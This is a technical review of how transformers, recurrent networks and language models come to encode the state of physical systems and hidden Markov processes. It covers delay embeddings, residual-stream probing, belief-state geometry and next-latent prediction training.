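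In *Delay Embedding Theory of Neural Sequence Models*, Ostrow, Eisen and Fiete (2024) trained one-layer transformers on noisy, partial measurements of a system and found that they also learned usable embeddings of it. State-space models, a family of recurrent networks, reconstructed the unmeasured variables better than the transformers did, even before training.

### From an observable system to a prediction rule

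Ross and colleagues connect observability to prediction. They study fields, such as the temperature on a grid of pixels, that a network receives only as averages over square patches. If y(t) is the frame of averages at time t, an autoregressive rule with history length k is a map g with

g(y(t−k+1), …, y(t)) = y(t+1).

By the paper's lemma, if the system is observable, there is a rule g that gives the next frame from the measurement history. Observability guarantees a map R that reconstructs the full state from that history. Advancing the state one step with f and measuring the result with m gives the next frame, so g = m ∘ f ∘ R.

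They then prove that the heat equation and the wave equation are not observable through patch averages when conductivity or wave speed is the same everywhere. For example, if a strip of pixels is divided into patches of four and its temperatures repeat 1, 0, −1, 0, every patch averages to zero. Under uniform conductivity, the pattern fades without changing shape, so the averages stay zero, just as they would for a strip whose temperature is zero everywhere. Uneven conductivity distorts the pattern as it fades, so some of it shows up in the averages.

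Ross and colleagues note that observability is a generic property, but the textbook versions of both equations are exceptions. For their main experiments, they therefore replaced the constant coefficient with a random one that varied from place to place.

For the heat equation with 16 pixels per patch, a single linear layer trained to predict the next frame of patch averages became more accurate as the history grew to 16 frames, but 20 frames brought no further gain. Sixteen frames contain as many numbers as there are pixels, which fits the theory, although an ordinary least-squares fit needed fewer frames. The layer did markedly worse with 16 frames on data with constant conductivity.

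Ross and colleagues attribute the worse result to the lack of observability, but their lemma holds in only one direction. Without observability, the pixels cannot be recovered from the averages, but the averages may still be predictable, because a pattern that never shows up in them cannot affect their prediction. With constant conductivity and a periodic grid, each wave in the averages mixes at most 16 finer waves, each of which fades at its own fixed rate, so an exact linear rule on 16 frames exists here as well. The error is probably larger because this rule was hard to fit, since the paper describes these regression problems as ill-conditioned.

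They also ran the full system in closed loop, giving it 16 true frames and letting it generate 100 more at full resolution. The error grew over time for the wave equation and shrank for the heat equation. The shrinking error is weak evidence of correct dynamics, because the true and predicted temperatures both even out eventually, even if the earlier predictions are wrong.

Nobody knows whether turbulent flow around a cylinder is observable through the measurement used in the paper, which treats the quality of the generated flow as evidence that it is. The paper also leaves open how to recognise a system that is only barely observable.

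### Two masses and one sensor

The clearest demonstration of the number of delays in a transformer is an experiment by Duthé and colleagues with two 1 kg masses. One spring connects the first mass to a wall, and another connects the two masses. The system is lightly damped and has natural frequencies of about 4.1 and 9.5 Hz. Its state has four numbers, a position and a velocity for each mass.

| Displacements supplied | Delays | Result |
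|---|---|---|
| Both masses | 3 | Both frequencies recovered |
| First mass only | 3 | No distinct peak at either frequency |
| First mass only | 4 | Both frequencies recovered |

The model used attention without a feed-forward network, as in the single-spring experiment. In the failed case, its attention switched rapidly between the three delays, while with four delays the pattern was more regular.

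Four is the dimension of the state, and for a linear system the reason is simple algebra. Each damped frequency contributes two eigenvalues to the update, so a record that contains both frequencies obeys

x(t+1) = a₁x(t) + a₂x(t−1) + a₃x(t−2) + a₄x(t−3).

A fixed linear rule with three delays has only three eigenvalues and cannot produce two frequencies. Three measurements cannot determine four unknowns. The last coefficient is not zero, so two states can agree on three successive positions and differ on the next one. The minimum of four delays matches the 2q delays of the linear theorem and is well below the nine that Takens' theorem would require for a set of dimension four.

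The failure with three delays depends on the model as well as the missing information. The recording is a single trajectory, which started with the first mass displaced by 10 mm. A trajectory is a curve, and three delays generically separate the points of a curve. A sufficiently flexible nonlinear network could therefore have fitted this recording with three delays, though the rule it learned would fail for most other starting positions.

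A recurrent network adds a further step, because it turns the measurements into hidden vectors. Ng and Kutz (2026), in *Linear Recurrent Neural Networks as Time-Delay Embeddings*, study the linear case

h(t+1) = Wh(t) + y(t) + b,

where h is the hidden vector, y the measurement and b a constant. Rearranged, the equation gives y(t) = h(t+1) − Wh(t) − b, so two successive hidden vectors return the measurement between them. A stack of hidden vectors thus contains a delay vector of the measurements. They show that the conversion between the two stacks stays well-conditioned for any number of delays if W is symmetric and shrinks every vector. They suggest this as a partial explanation of why the eigenvalues of trained recurrent networks tend to lie inside the unit circle.

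The result applies to a stack of hidden vectors, but the network's state is a single vector. If h is one number and y is the oscillator's position, one hidden value cannot determine both position and velocity, but three successive values determine two positions, and therefore the state. Ng and Kutz also emphasise that the measurements must already form an embedding. If they leave out part of the state, the network cannot recover it.

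### Unknown constants as part of the state

So far the oscillator's θ was known. If it varies between recordings, we can treat it as a third state coordinate with the update rule

θ(t+1) = θ(t).

The state is now (x, v/ω, θ), and a window has to determine all three coordinates. As the previous section showed, three exact positions give cos(θ) unless the middle one is zero. For example, the positions 1, 0, −1 are consistent with every frequency. The next position is −2cos(θ), which is −1 for θ = 60°, 0 for 90° and 1 for 120°, so determining the three coordinates takes four measurements in this case. The fourth is always enough if the spring is moving, because the position cannot be zero twice in a row when θ lies strictly between 0° and 180°. Noise makes the estimate of cos(θ) unreliable even when the middle position is only close to zero, because the formula divides by twice that position.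 If it is 0.02, an error of 0.01 in one of the outer positions changes the estimate by 0.25.

Two ambiguities remain however long the window is. A spring at rest produces only zeros, so its frequency can't be determined from them. Because the cosine is the same for θ and 360° − θ, a spring whose phase advances by 300° per step produces the same positions as one whose phase advances by 60°. Sampling more than twice per period rules out the second ambiguity.

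We can add mass and stiffness to the state in the same way, but free motion depends only on their ratio, so doubling both leaves every position unchanged. A network trained on positions could therefore learn the ratio but not the mass, even from perfect data.

Duthé and colleagues trained a transformer on flow past a cylinder, giving it the velocity at one point. The Reynolds number, the ratio of inertial to viscous forces, was an unknown constant that differed between recordings. They counted it as one extra dimension, assumed at most three dimensions in all, and found windows of five to seven measurements adequate. One version of the model also received the Reynolds number as an input.

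Both versions predicted the next measurement well, but only the informed version's internal vectors separated the different flows. When Duthé and colleagues reconstructed the entire velocity field from those vectors, the error was about 70 times larger for the uninformed version. Training a network to predict the next measurement does not guarantee that it retains a constant, even if the window contains enough information to identify it.

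### States that no record can separate

If two different states produce the same measurements now and at every later step, so do their successors. We can therefore merge each group of such states into a single state, and the update rule is still well defined. The merged system is a factor of the original, and it is the most we can learn from a record of measurements.

A window of measurements can fail to determine the physical state because a measurement is missing. If the second mass hung from its own spring, unconnected to the first, measurements of the first mass would determine only that mass's position and velocity. In the actual experiment, a spring connected the two masses, which made the second observable through measurements of the first.

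Symmetry can also prevent measurements from determining the state. Let σ be a symmetry of the dynamics, so that f(σ(s)) = σ(f(s)), and suppose it leaves the measurement unchanged, so that m(σ(s)) = m(s). The states s and σ(s) then produce identical records. The oscillator has such a symmetry, because reversing the signs of position and velocity gives another valid motion. A sensor that reports x can distinguish the two motions because its reading changes from x to −x, but a sensor that reports x² cannot.

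At θ = 60°, the positions 1, 0.5, −0.5, −1, −0.5, 0.5 become the squares

1, 0.25, 0.25, 1, 0.25, 0.25.

The positions repeat every six steps and the squares every three. In general, squaring a cosine doubles its frequency, so the merged system turns by 2θ per step instead of θ. Even if a network predicted the squares perfectly, its windows from true records would not be conjugate to the oscillator. The oscillator is not even a factor of them, because a factor map cannot turn a cycle of three steps into one of six. A single reading of the sign of x, taken when x is not zero, would separate the two motions, but further training on the squares cannot reveal that sign.

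## Reading a compact state from the residual stream

A window of measurements can serve as a state, but it is usually much larger than the physics requires. A hundred positions of a spring with known frequency contain only two independent numbers, and a trained network might compute those two numbers somewhere between its input and its prediction. For a one-layer transformer, Duthé and colleagues treat the vector that enters the feed-forward network as the effective state. This vector is the sum of the newest token's embedding and the output of attention.

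### The newest measurement and a weighted average

Write e(t) for the embedding of the newest measurement and z(t) for the attention output at the same position. The proposed state is

h(t) = e(t) + z(t),

and the feed-forward network F turns it into a prediction, x̂(t+1) = F(h(t)). (From here to the end of the section, h is this vector and not the change of coordinates in the definition of conjugacy.)

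To see what h contains, suppose each measurement is a single number. The embedding multiplies it by a learned vector w, so e(t) = x(t)w. Let α(ℓ) be the attention weight on the token ℓ steps back, and let the matrix V turn embeddings into values. The weights are positive and add up to one, so

z(t) = Σ α(ℓ) e(t−ℓ)V = x̄(t) wV, with x̄(t) = Σ α(ℓ) x(t−ℓ).

Attention therefore contributes one number, a weighted average of the delays, and

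h(t) = x(t) w + x̄(t) wV.

However many dimensions h has, it stays in the plane spanned by w and wV. It holds the newest measurement and an average that does not depend on the order of the older measurements.

This derivation leaves out position codes, learned vectors that many models add to each embedding to mark its place in the window. With position codes, the weights can favour particular delays and h can leave the plane. Duthé and colleagues trained most of their models both with and without them.

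### One spring and the signs of the weights

The spring experiment from the first section tested attention alone, without e(t) or a feed-forward network. If c is the output multiplier, and leaving aside a term from the position codes, the prediction from two delays is

x̂(t+1) = c α(0) x(t) + c α(1) x(t−1).

The stiff spring (2000 N/m) vibrates at 7.12 Hz, so its phase advances by about 102° per sample. Its two negative coefficients require c = −1.42 and weights of 0.31 and 0.69. The spectrum of the trained network's rule peaked near 7.12 Hz.

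For the softer spring (500 N/m), the frequency drops to 3.56 Hz and the phase advance drops to about 51°. The exact coefficients are about 1.24 and −0.98, and a single head cannot produce these opposite signs. The forecast still looked like an oscillation, but its spectrum had no distinct peak at the spring's frequency.

Two heads have separate weights and separate multipliers, so the coefficient at delay ℓ becomes

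c₁ α₁(ℓ) + c₂ α₂(ℓ).

Duthé and colleagues trained such a model on the softer spring. It learned c₁ = 1.087 and c₂ = −1.244 and reproduced the motion, but it probably did not learn the spring's own rule. Each head's attention weights add up to one, so the two coefficients must add up to 1.087 − 1.244 = −0.157, whereas the exact coefficients add up to about 0.26. The attention weights depend on the measured positions and presumably vary over the cycle in a way that makes up the difference on this recording.

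Keeping e(t) would also have solved the problem with a single head. The newest position then has its own coefficient, say 2.22. If attention contributes −0.98 at both delays, the totals are 1.24 for the newest position and −0.98 for the older one, as required. With more than two delays, the older positions would still have to share one sign. The failure at 500 N/m therefore applies to attention in isolation, as Duthé and colleagues present it, and not to h.

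### A limit cycle in the readout

The full readout, with e(t) and a feed-forward network, first appears in the Van der Pol experiment from the previous section. The oscillator obeys

x″ = 0.5(1 − x²)x′ − x.

All its trajectories except the one that rests at the origin approach the same closed orbit, called a limit cycle. Duthé and colleagues simulated 1,500 short trajectories from random starting points, sampled every 0.1 time units, and tested the networks on a long trajectory close to the limit cycle. The table gives the one-step errors with only positions as input, averaged over ten training runs for each neural network.

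| Model | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Feed-forward network, current position only | 0.025 |
| Polynomial regression on five positions | 0.0022 |
| Transformer, one-dimensional h, no position codes | 0.0018 |
| Transformer, two-dimensional h, no position codes | 0.0018 |
| Transformer, one-dimensional h, position codes | 0.00058 |
| Transformer, two-dimensional h, position codes | 0.00002 |

Without position codes, the attention weights settled close to one fifth each. The average x̄(t) therefore lags x(t) by about two samples, so x(t) − x̄(t) is roughly 0.2 times the velocity. This difference gives a crude estimate of the velocity, which is the missing half of the state.

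In the one-dimensional models, each position on the cycle corresponds to two values of h, depending on the phase. Prediction requires these two values, but a one-dimensional h cannot be the full state even on the limit cycle, because any continuous function from a closed loop to a line has the same value at two different points. In the two-dimensional models, h traces a closed loop, which Duthé and colleagues interpret as a sign that the representation is aligned with the oscillator's dynamics.

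I would not put much weight on the loop alone.

Any two quantities that repeat with the motion trace a closed curve when plotted against each other. The plot would be a loop even for an untrained network with roughly equal attention weights, because it would show x(t) against a recent average. The low prediction error is better evidence than the loop that h distinguishes the phases of the cycle.

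### Folding and unfolding a surface

The reaction–diffusion experiment is more demanding because the states fill a surface. The Chafee–Infante equation,

∂u/∂t = u − u³ + 0.16 ∂²u/∂x²,

describes a quantity u along a line that is held at zero at both ends. After an initial transient, its states lie close to a two-dimensional surface. Duthé and colleagues approximated u by three sine waves, whose amplitudes serve as coordinates, and recorded u at a single point near one end of the line. The networks received five successive readings, the number Takens' theorem prescribes for a two-dimensional set.

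With a two-dimensional h, results varied widely between training runs, and some runs did worse than a feed-forward network that saw only the current reading. Plotted over many states, h formed a thickened curve instead of a surface, so physically different states had nearly the same h. With a three-dimensional h, the median error was lowest, and the plots showed an unfolded structure in all but one run. In the model examined in detail, the third coordinate is a function of the second, so h covers a two-dimensional surface, and the amplitudes of the three sine waves depend on position on that surface.

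Duthé and colleagues conclude that two dimensions force the network to compress the delays too early, while a third lets it unfold the surface before the feed-forward network projects it down. The third dimension probably makes a good solution easier to find during training, since capacity alone cannot explain the improvement. Without position codes, h lies in a plane whether it has two dimensions or three, so the third coordinate adds no information, yet position codes made no systematic difference to the errors.

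Symmetry by itself does not explain why distant states nearly overlap in their plots when only two delays are used. They also suggest that symmetry makes the problem harder, since −u is a solution whenever u is. But reversing the sign of u also reverses the sensor's reading, so the two solutions have different records, like the spring observed through x instead of x².

### A prediction without an update

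The feed-forward network maps h(t) to the next measurement, not to h(t+1). To obtain h(t+1), the transformer returns to the window, drops the oldest measurement and computes attention again. With five equal weights, the average changes by

x̄(t+1) = x̄(t) + (x(t+1) − x(t−4))/5,

and x(t−4) is not part of h(t). Take the windows (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 1) and (0.5, 1, 0, 0, 0), with the newest entry first. Both have the same newest entry and the same average, so they give the same h and the same prediction. One step later their averages differ by 0.2.

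On true recordings the missing entry may be recoverable. For the frictionless spring with θ = 60°, the five-position average is

x̄ = −0.1x − 0.173v/ω,

so x and x̄ determine the velocity, and with it x(t−4). Here h is a genuine state as long as the window comes from a true trajectory. At θ = 72° the five positions span exactly one period and their average is always zero. Now h contains only the current position, and the same readout with the same weights is no longer a state.

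In a one-layer transformer, h(t) also has no direct causal effect on later steps, because later positions attend to the embeddings of earlier measurements and never to h(t). If someone replaced h(t) with a different vector that gave the same prediction, every later output would stay the same, even in closed loop. Information about the past reaches each step through the window of measurements, which the network summarizes afresh in h. Duthé and colleagues measure how well h predicts measurements and how it relates to physical coordinates, but they do not test whether h(t) predicts h(t+1), a requirement the next section discusses.

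### Choosing a layer

A one-layer transformer has only one obvious place to read h, but a deep one has a vector at every layer. The last layer may not be the best choice, because its vector only has to contain the information needed to make the next prediction.

*Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) trained linear probes on every layer of several video transformers. A linear probe is a linear regression or classifier trained to predict a known quantity from a model's activations. In one test, the probes were trained to distinguish physically possible videos from impossible ones, such as a cube turning into a cone. In the V-JEPA 2 models, accuracy jumped from about 50% (chance) to between 85% and 95% around one third of the way through the network. It peaked in the middle layers and declined towards the output.

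In videos of a rolling ball, the probes also recovered the two components of velocity at different depths, speed from the early layers and direction only from about one third of the way up. Someone who probed only an early layer might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't represent direction. Because these models encode a whole clip at once instead of forecasting it step by step, the experiment shows where motion is readable, but not where a state that advances in time might be.

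Readable information is not always information that the network uses. *Dissecting Chronos* examined a transformer for time-series forecasting.

*Dissecting Chronos* (2026) found that removing features from the middle of that model's encoder damaged forecasts most, while progressively removing the final layer's features, which were richer in meaning, improved forecasts.

Kayal and Dashti note that the representations in adjacent layers are almost linear transformations of each other, so the exact layer matters less than the region of the network. Small differences can still add up over many layers.

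### How many dimensions to keep

A model can encode a quantity in far more coordinates than are needed to specify it. The direction of a rolling ball, for example, is a single angle. To count the coordinates that encode it, Joseph and colleagues trained a probe, removed the direction in activation space that the probe had used, and trained another on what remained, repeating this until the probes did no better than chance. This took 40 to 50 rounds a third of the way through the model and up to 80 near the output.

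They also tried to change the encoded angle by altering the activations. Altering them along one probe direction left an average error of more than 80° from the target, while altering them along all the probe directions at layer 8 brought the error below 0.5°. They judged success by the angle a probe decoded afterwards, so the test does not show that the model's own predictions would have changed.

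The state may have fewer than 50 dimensions despite this finding. A closed loop is one-dimensional even if it winds through 50 coordinates, and in the reaction–diffusion experiment h covered a two-dimensional surface in three-dimensional space. A conjugacy depends on the loop or surface itself, not on the number of coordinates that a linear method counts.

Other networks encode physics more compactly. Duthé and colleagues cite work by Fear and colleagues on a large model trained on physical simulations. Adding or subtracting a single direction in that model induced or suppressed a feature such as vorticity or diffusion.

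### Discarding directions that later layers ignore

Activations vary from input to input along some directions that have no effect on the network's later computation. If the candidate state includes these directions, two state vectors may differ even though they have the same effect on that computation.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, remove such directions in two steps. They first drop directions along which the activations hardly vary. They then compute the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's features with respect to the current ones, over the whole data set, and drop directions that do not affect the next layer. The method isolated relevant features in a small modular addition network and an image classifier, but did not substantially improve interpretability in two language models.

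Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *FishBack*, measure the effect on the final prediction instead. If a small change δ is made to the vector at some layer, the predicted distribution moves by approximately

½ δᵀGδ, with G = JᵀHJ,

where J is the Jacobian from that layer to the last one and H measures how sensitive the output probabilities are to the last layer's vector. The movement is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. Directions with Gδ = 0 leave the prediction unchanged to this order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) uses the same kind of measure and argues that most of the 4,096 directions in its model's residual stream have no effect on behaviour.

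Both papers wanted to steer language models, for which the immediate output is a sensible target. For finding a state it is too narrow. Suppose a network holds the spring's x and v/ω and predicts

x(t+1) = cos(θ)x + sin(θ)v/ω.

Adding sin(θ) to x and subtracting cos(θ) from v/ω leaves this prediction unchanged, so that direction has zero length under G. But the position one step later changes by −sin(θ), which is −0.87 at θ = 60°. Pruning by the next prediction alone would therefore discard one of the state's two dimensions. A network that predicts one real number has a G of rank one, so this pruning would leave a single dimension for any system.

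We can fix this by keeping every direction that affects any of the next several predictions. For the spring, two predictions are enough unless sin(θ) = 0. This follows from the same rank test that shows whether two positions determine the state.

### Three masses in a language model

All these choices arise in *Uncovering Spontaneous Physics Representations in In-Context Learning*, where Song, Bae and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen3-14B, a language model trained on text, to forecast the motion of three masses connected by springs. The prompt listed the three positions at each time step as decimal numbers, with a bar before each number and a marker at the end of the step. The model reads every digit as a separate token, so one time step takes more than a dozen tokens.

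The residual stream therefore advances many times per physical step, so researchers have to choose which token represents time t. Song and colleagues read the vector at the bar just before the third mass's position. By then the model has received the new positions of the first two masses but not the third, so the vector doesn't correspond to t or t+1 alone. It also may not contain all the information the model can use, because attention can still retrieve earlier numbers from their tokens.

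Song and colleagues ran the forecasts partly in closed loop. At each of 32 steps, they supplied the true positions of the first two masses, and the model generated only the third. Given these positions and known masses and stiffnesses, the remaining state is just the third mass's position and velocity. Accuracy improved as the prompt grew from 32 to 512 past time steps.

Song and colleagues then correlated each of the vector's 5,120 coordinates with physical quantities in 11 of the model's 40 layers, and reported the 30 highest correlations per layer. The strongest were with the Lagrangian, the kinetic energy minus the potential energy. Correlations with the Lagrangian were weak in early layers, rose towards the middle and then levelled off or declined slightly. Correlations with energy were stronger for longer prompts, and weaker for failed forecasts than for successful ones.

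Searching thousands of coordinates will produce some high correlations by chance, so Song and colleagues compared energy with random values on the same scale, which correlated less. A fair control would also vary as slowly as energy does. Without friction, total energy is constant along each trajectory, so a correlation with it reflects only differences between trajectories, such as their amplitudes.

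In Qwen3 models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the highest correlation with the Lagrangian grew with model size and occurred at about the same relative depth. Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 had clearly different profiles across their layers, so a layer chosen for one family may be wrong for another.

To test whether the forecasts use these coordinates, Song and colleagues multiplied each coordinate by the gradient of the log-probability of the digits the model generated. Coordinates that correlated more strongly with energy tended to have larger products, but this was not true for displacement. This suggests that the energy signal is more than a copy of the input numbers, although a gradient describes only the effect of very small changes. In an earlier version of the paper, they deleted energy-correlated features, which made the forecasts worse. They compared the results only with the unmodified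 model, so deleting other features might have done as much harm.

Even a perfect readout of energy would not be a state, because a single frictionless spring has the same energy at every point on a circle around the origin in the (x, v) plane. The Lagrangian distinguishes some of these points, but the two quantities together determine only the magnitudes of x and v, not their signs. Energy is a factor of the physics with an exact but trivial update rule, E(t+1) = E(t), and it cannot predict the next position. In the one-layer transformer, h does predict the next position, but no update rule for it has been demonstrated.

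## Requiring the state to update itself: belief states and next-latent training

Some researchers address the missing update rule by deriving the ideal summary of the past and how each token should change it, then looking for that summary in trained networks. Others change the training so that the network's own vector has to follow an update rule.

### The belief state and its update

The ideal summary is called a belief state. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, define it for a sequence of tokens X(1), …, X(T). A vector b(t) computed from the first t tokens is a belief state if

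P(X(t+1), …, X(T) | b(t)) = P(X(t+1), …, X(T) | X(1), …, X(t)).

Forecasts of the whole future from b(t) alone are then as good as forecasts from the complete record. The complete record also satisfies the definition, so a belief state need not be compact.

The update is easiest to see in a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random between hidden states and emits a token with every move. Let T(x) be the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the probability of moving from state i to state j while emitting x. An observer who knows these matrices keeps a row vector η with the probability of each hidden state. When the token x arrives, Bayes' rule gives the new vector

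η′ = ηT(x) / (ηT(x)**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones. The denominator is the probability the observer had given to x, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to one.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a process that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. The observer does not know where in the cycle the record begins.

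| Tokens seen | Fixed 0 is next | Fixed 1 is next | Random bit is next | Probability that the next token is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

The last two records give the same next-token forecast but different beliefs, so the forecast does not determine the belief. After the record 0, 1, the token after next is certainly a 0, while after the record 1, 0, it is a 0 with probability 1/4.

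Once two exact positions have determined the state of a spring of known frequency, the belief is the physical state, and Bayes' rule reduces to the physical update map.

### Beliefs in the residual stream

Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on hidden Markov data and tested whether beliefs about the hidden state could be read from the residual stream. Their main process, Mess3, has three hidden states and three tokens. A belief is three probabilities that add up to one, so it is a point in a triangle. Each token has its own Bayes map on the triangle, and applying the three maps repeatedly in every possible order produces a fractal of smaller and smaller copies.

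They computed the correct belief b for every input sequence, recorded the network's 64-dimensional final vector a, and fitted the linear regression b ≈ Wa + c. The fitted points reproduced the fractal. It emerged gradually during training, and it also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and plotted the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped every point to the centre of the triangle, so the shape did not come from the fitting procedure.

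A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 exactly when the first two differ. An observer can hold 36 distinct beliefs about its hidden state, many of which give the same next-token forecast. Shai and colleagues could not recover these beliefs well from the final layer, or from any other single layer, but they could from the vectors of all layers joined together, because the network spread the beliefs across layers. Distances between the recovered beliefs matched distances between the true ones (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-token forecasts (R² = 0.31).

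Later work extended the result to less artificial data. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) found that when the data come from independent parts, the network stores the belief about each part in its own orthogonal subspace. Two independent three-state processes therefore need four dimensions (2 + 2) instead of the eight needed for a joint belief over all nine combinations. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) let two processes influence each other and recovered the beliefs about both with an R² of at least 0.992. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) hid a variable with eight possible values in ordinary-looking documents. The belief about it was again readable, though noisier than an ideal observer's.

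These regressions show that a vector contains the belief at each moment, but Shai and colleagues write that they did not directly test whether the network obtains each belief from the previous one.

### A sum instead of a sequence of updates

A one-layer transformer cannot apply Bayes' rule token by token, because its attention reads all earlier tokens at once and forms a weighted sum. Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out which sum comes closest and compared it with trained networks. If S(t) is the hidden state and π its distribution before any token arrives, the sum is

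r(t) = π + Σ [P(S(t) | X(s)) − π], summed over s = 1, …, t.

Each bracket is the correction from observing one token alone. In Mess3, the process moves to each of the other two states with probability x, then emits the new state's most likely token with probability α. The correction from a token is multiplied by ζ = 1 − 3x at each later step.

The trained networks closely followed this formula. The attention weight on a token n steps back was roughly proportional to ζⁿ and hardly depended on which token it was. The value vectors formed three clusters pointing towards the corners of the belief triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that matched r(t), which the feed-forward network then reshaped to match the correct beliefs. The match was good for α between 0.2 and 0.6 and worsened gradually outside that range.

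As the same token repeats, the sum needs a larger correction to match Bayes' rule. With x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, Bayes' rule gives the token's preferred state a probability of 0.735 after two tokens, while the sum gives 0.747. After a long run, Bayes' rule settles at 0.818 and the sum at 0.926. The gap grows because the sum counts every repetition in full, although each one adds less new information.

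If x exceeds 1/3, ζ is negative and the corrections alternate in sign. One head cannot produce alternating signs, and Piotrowski and colleagues found that single-head networks learned an incomplete geometry and predicted worse. Adding a second head fixed this, as it did for the soft spring studied by Duthé and colleagues.

For Mess3 the sum can also be rewritten as a recurrence. Let d(t) = r(t) − π. Then

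d(t+1) = ζ d(t) + (the new token's correction).

So r(t) follows an exact update rule, even though the network recomputes it from the tokens at every position. Whether a vector has an update rule depends on its successive values, not on whether the network computes each value from the last. One can test for such a rule without knowing how the network computes the vector.

### Why next-token training is not enough

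Despite the success with Mess3, accurate prediction does not always produce a belief state in the final layer. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) proves this with an example of two equally likely sequences, ACA and BCB. The second letter is C in both, so a network can give the initial A and B the same final-layer vector and still predict perfectly. When C arrives, the network uses attention to retrieve the A or B from the first position and predicts the last letter. The final-layer vector at the first position is not a belief state, because it does not determine how the sequence ends. It also has no update rule, since the same vector followed by the same token leads to two different vectors.

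In this example, the missing letter is still present in the lower layers of the same position. With the longer sequences ACCA and BCCB, no layer at the first C needs to contain the A or B, because the next letter is always C. Attention can retrieve the letter from the first position one step later. Shai and colleagues hypothesized that the best possible prediction requires the complete belief somewhere in the layers of every position. The longer example shows that it does not, although training may still favour storing the complete belief at every position.

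The same can happen with the spring. Suppose the final vector contains only the predicted next position, p(t) = x(t+1). In the recording for θ = 60°, p is −0.5 both after the positions 1 and 0.5 and after −0.5 and −1. The new measurement matches the prediction in both cases, so it adds no information. But the next prediction has to be −1 in the first case and 0.5 in the second. The network can get both right by looking up the earlier position in its window, so minimizing its prediction error does not require it to keep that position in the final vector.

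Predicting several future tokens separately does not fully solve the problem either. Hu and colleagues use the sequences DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA, in which the first letter determines whether the third repeats the second. After either D or S, the second and third letters are each equally likely to be A or B, so a network that predicts them separately can again represent D and S the same way.

Their own solution adds a second transformer that reads the sequence backwards. Given a beginning and an ending, the model predicts the token after the beginning and the token before the ending. If it does so perfectly, the forward vector is a belief state, because the model can generate the rest of the sequence from it in reverse order. Training takes a lot of compute because the method uses pairs of beginnings and endings. Teoh and colleagues measured 0.89 training steps per second, compared with 3.09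 for an ordinary transformer.

### Next-latent prediction

Teoh and colleagues reach the same guarantee more cheaply by training the vector to be predictable from its predecessor. They call the method next-latent prediction, or NextLat. It uses the final-layer vector h(t) and imposes two conditions. For an ordinary, deterministic transformer they are:

1. Next-token consistency: h(t) gives the correct probabilities for X(t+1).
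2. Transition consistency: h(t+1) = g(h(t), X(t+1)) for some function g.

Their theorem is that h(t) is a belief state if both conditions hold at every position. The proof is by induction, backwards from the end of the sequence. At position T−1 only one token remains, and the first condition gives its probabilities from h(T−1), so h(T−1) is a belief state. For the inductive step, assume that h(k+1) is a belief state. The first condition gives the probabilities of X(k+1) from h(k). For each possible value of that token, the second condition gives h(k+1), which determines the probabilities of everything after it. Multiplying the probability of X(k+1) by the probability of the tokens that follow it gives the probability of the whole remaining sequence, so h(k) is a belief state.

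Both conditions are needed, because the merged vectors for A and B satisfy only the first, and a vector that never changes satisfies only the second. The theorem does not guarantee a compact state, however, because a vector that encoded the entire history would satisfy both conditions.

In practice, g is a three-layer feed-forward network that outputs the change in the vector, and it trains together with the transformer. The training loss has three terms:

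L = L(next token) + λ₁ · |h(t+1) − ĥ(t+1)| + λ₂ · KL(p(· | h(t+1)) ‖ p(· | ĥ(t+1))).

Here ĥ(t+1) = g(h(t), X(t+1)). The bars in the second term stand for a smoothed absolute difference, and the third term compares the token probabilities computed from the true and predicted vectors. The training treats h(t+1) as a fixed target, because otherwise the network could reduce the error by making all its vectors alike. Teoh and colleagues also apply g repeatedly, up to d steps ahead, with the true tokens as input, although d = 1 is enough for the theorem. After training they can discard g, and the transformer runs as usual.

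The function g must not have access to the full history. Teoh and colleagues point out that if g could attend to all earlier vectors, it could look up any information missing from h(t), so h(t) would no longer have to contain that information. As a compromise, they suggest giving g a window of the last few vectors. The state would then be the whole window.

### Measured effects on compactness and world models

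The most relevant experiment uses random taxi routes through Manhattan, written as sequences of turns. The true state is the current intersection and the destination, and the street map determines how it changes with each turn. All the models made legal next turns 100% of the time, so comparing them requires other measures.

| Training | Valid routes | Same continuation after different routes to the same place | Effective dimension of h | Valid routes despite forced detours |
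|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 97.0% | 0.65 | 160.1 | 85% |
| Several future tokens | 98.1% | 0.64 | 57.7 | 95% |
| NextLat | 98.7% | 0.71 | 52.7 | 95% |
| True map | 100% | 1.00 | – | 100% |

The effective dimension estimates how many directions the vectors use. NextLat reduced it to a third, but predicting several tokens had almost the same effect and made the model equally robust to detours. NextLat's distinct advantage is in the third column, the measure closest to the definition of a state, since two histories that lead to the same state should have the same future. The NextLat model still treated equivalent histories differently in 29% of cases.

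On Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, NextLat with d = 1 raised accuracy from 33.1% to 54.8%. Accuracy was 50.7% with only the vector-matching term and 38.2% with only the token-probability term, so most of the gain came from making the vector predictable. The effect on ordinary language was smaller. In models with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy on standard benchmarks rose from 58.82% to 59.21%, while next-token prediction became slightly worse. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Brasoveanu, Takmaz and Dotlačil, 2026) used the one-step version in small language models and found a significant benefit, though it was secondary to the benefit from the paper's change of architecture.

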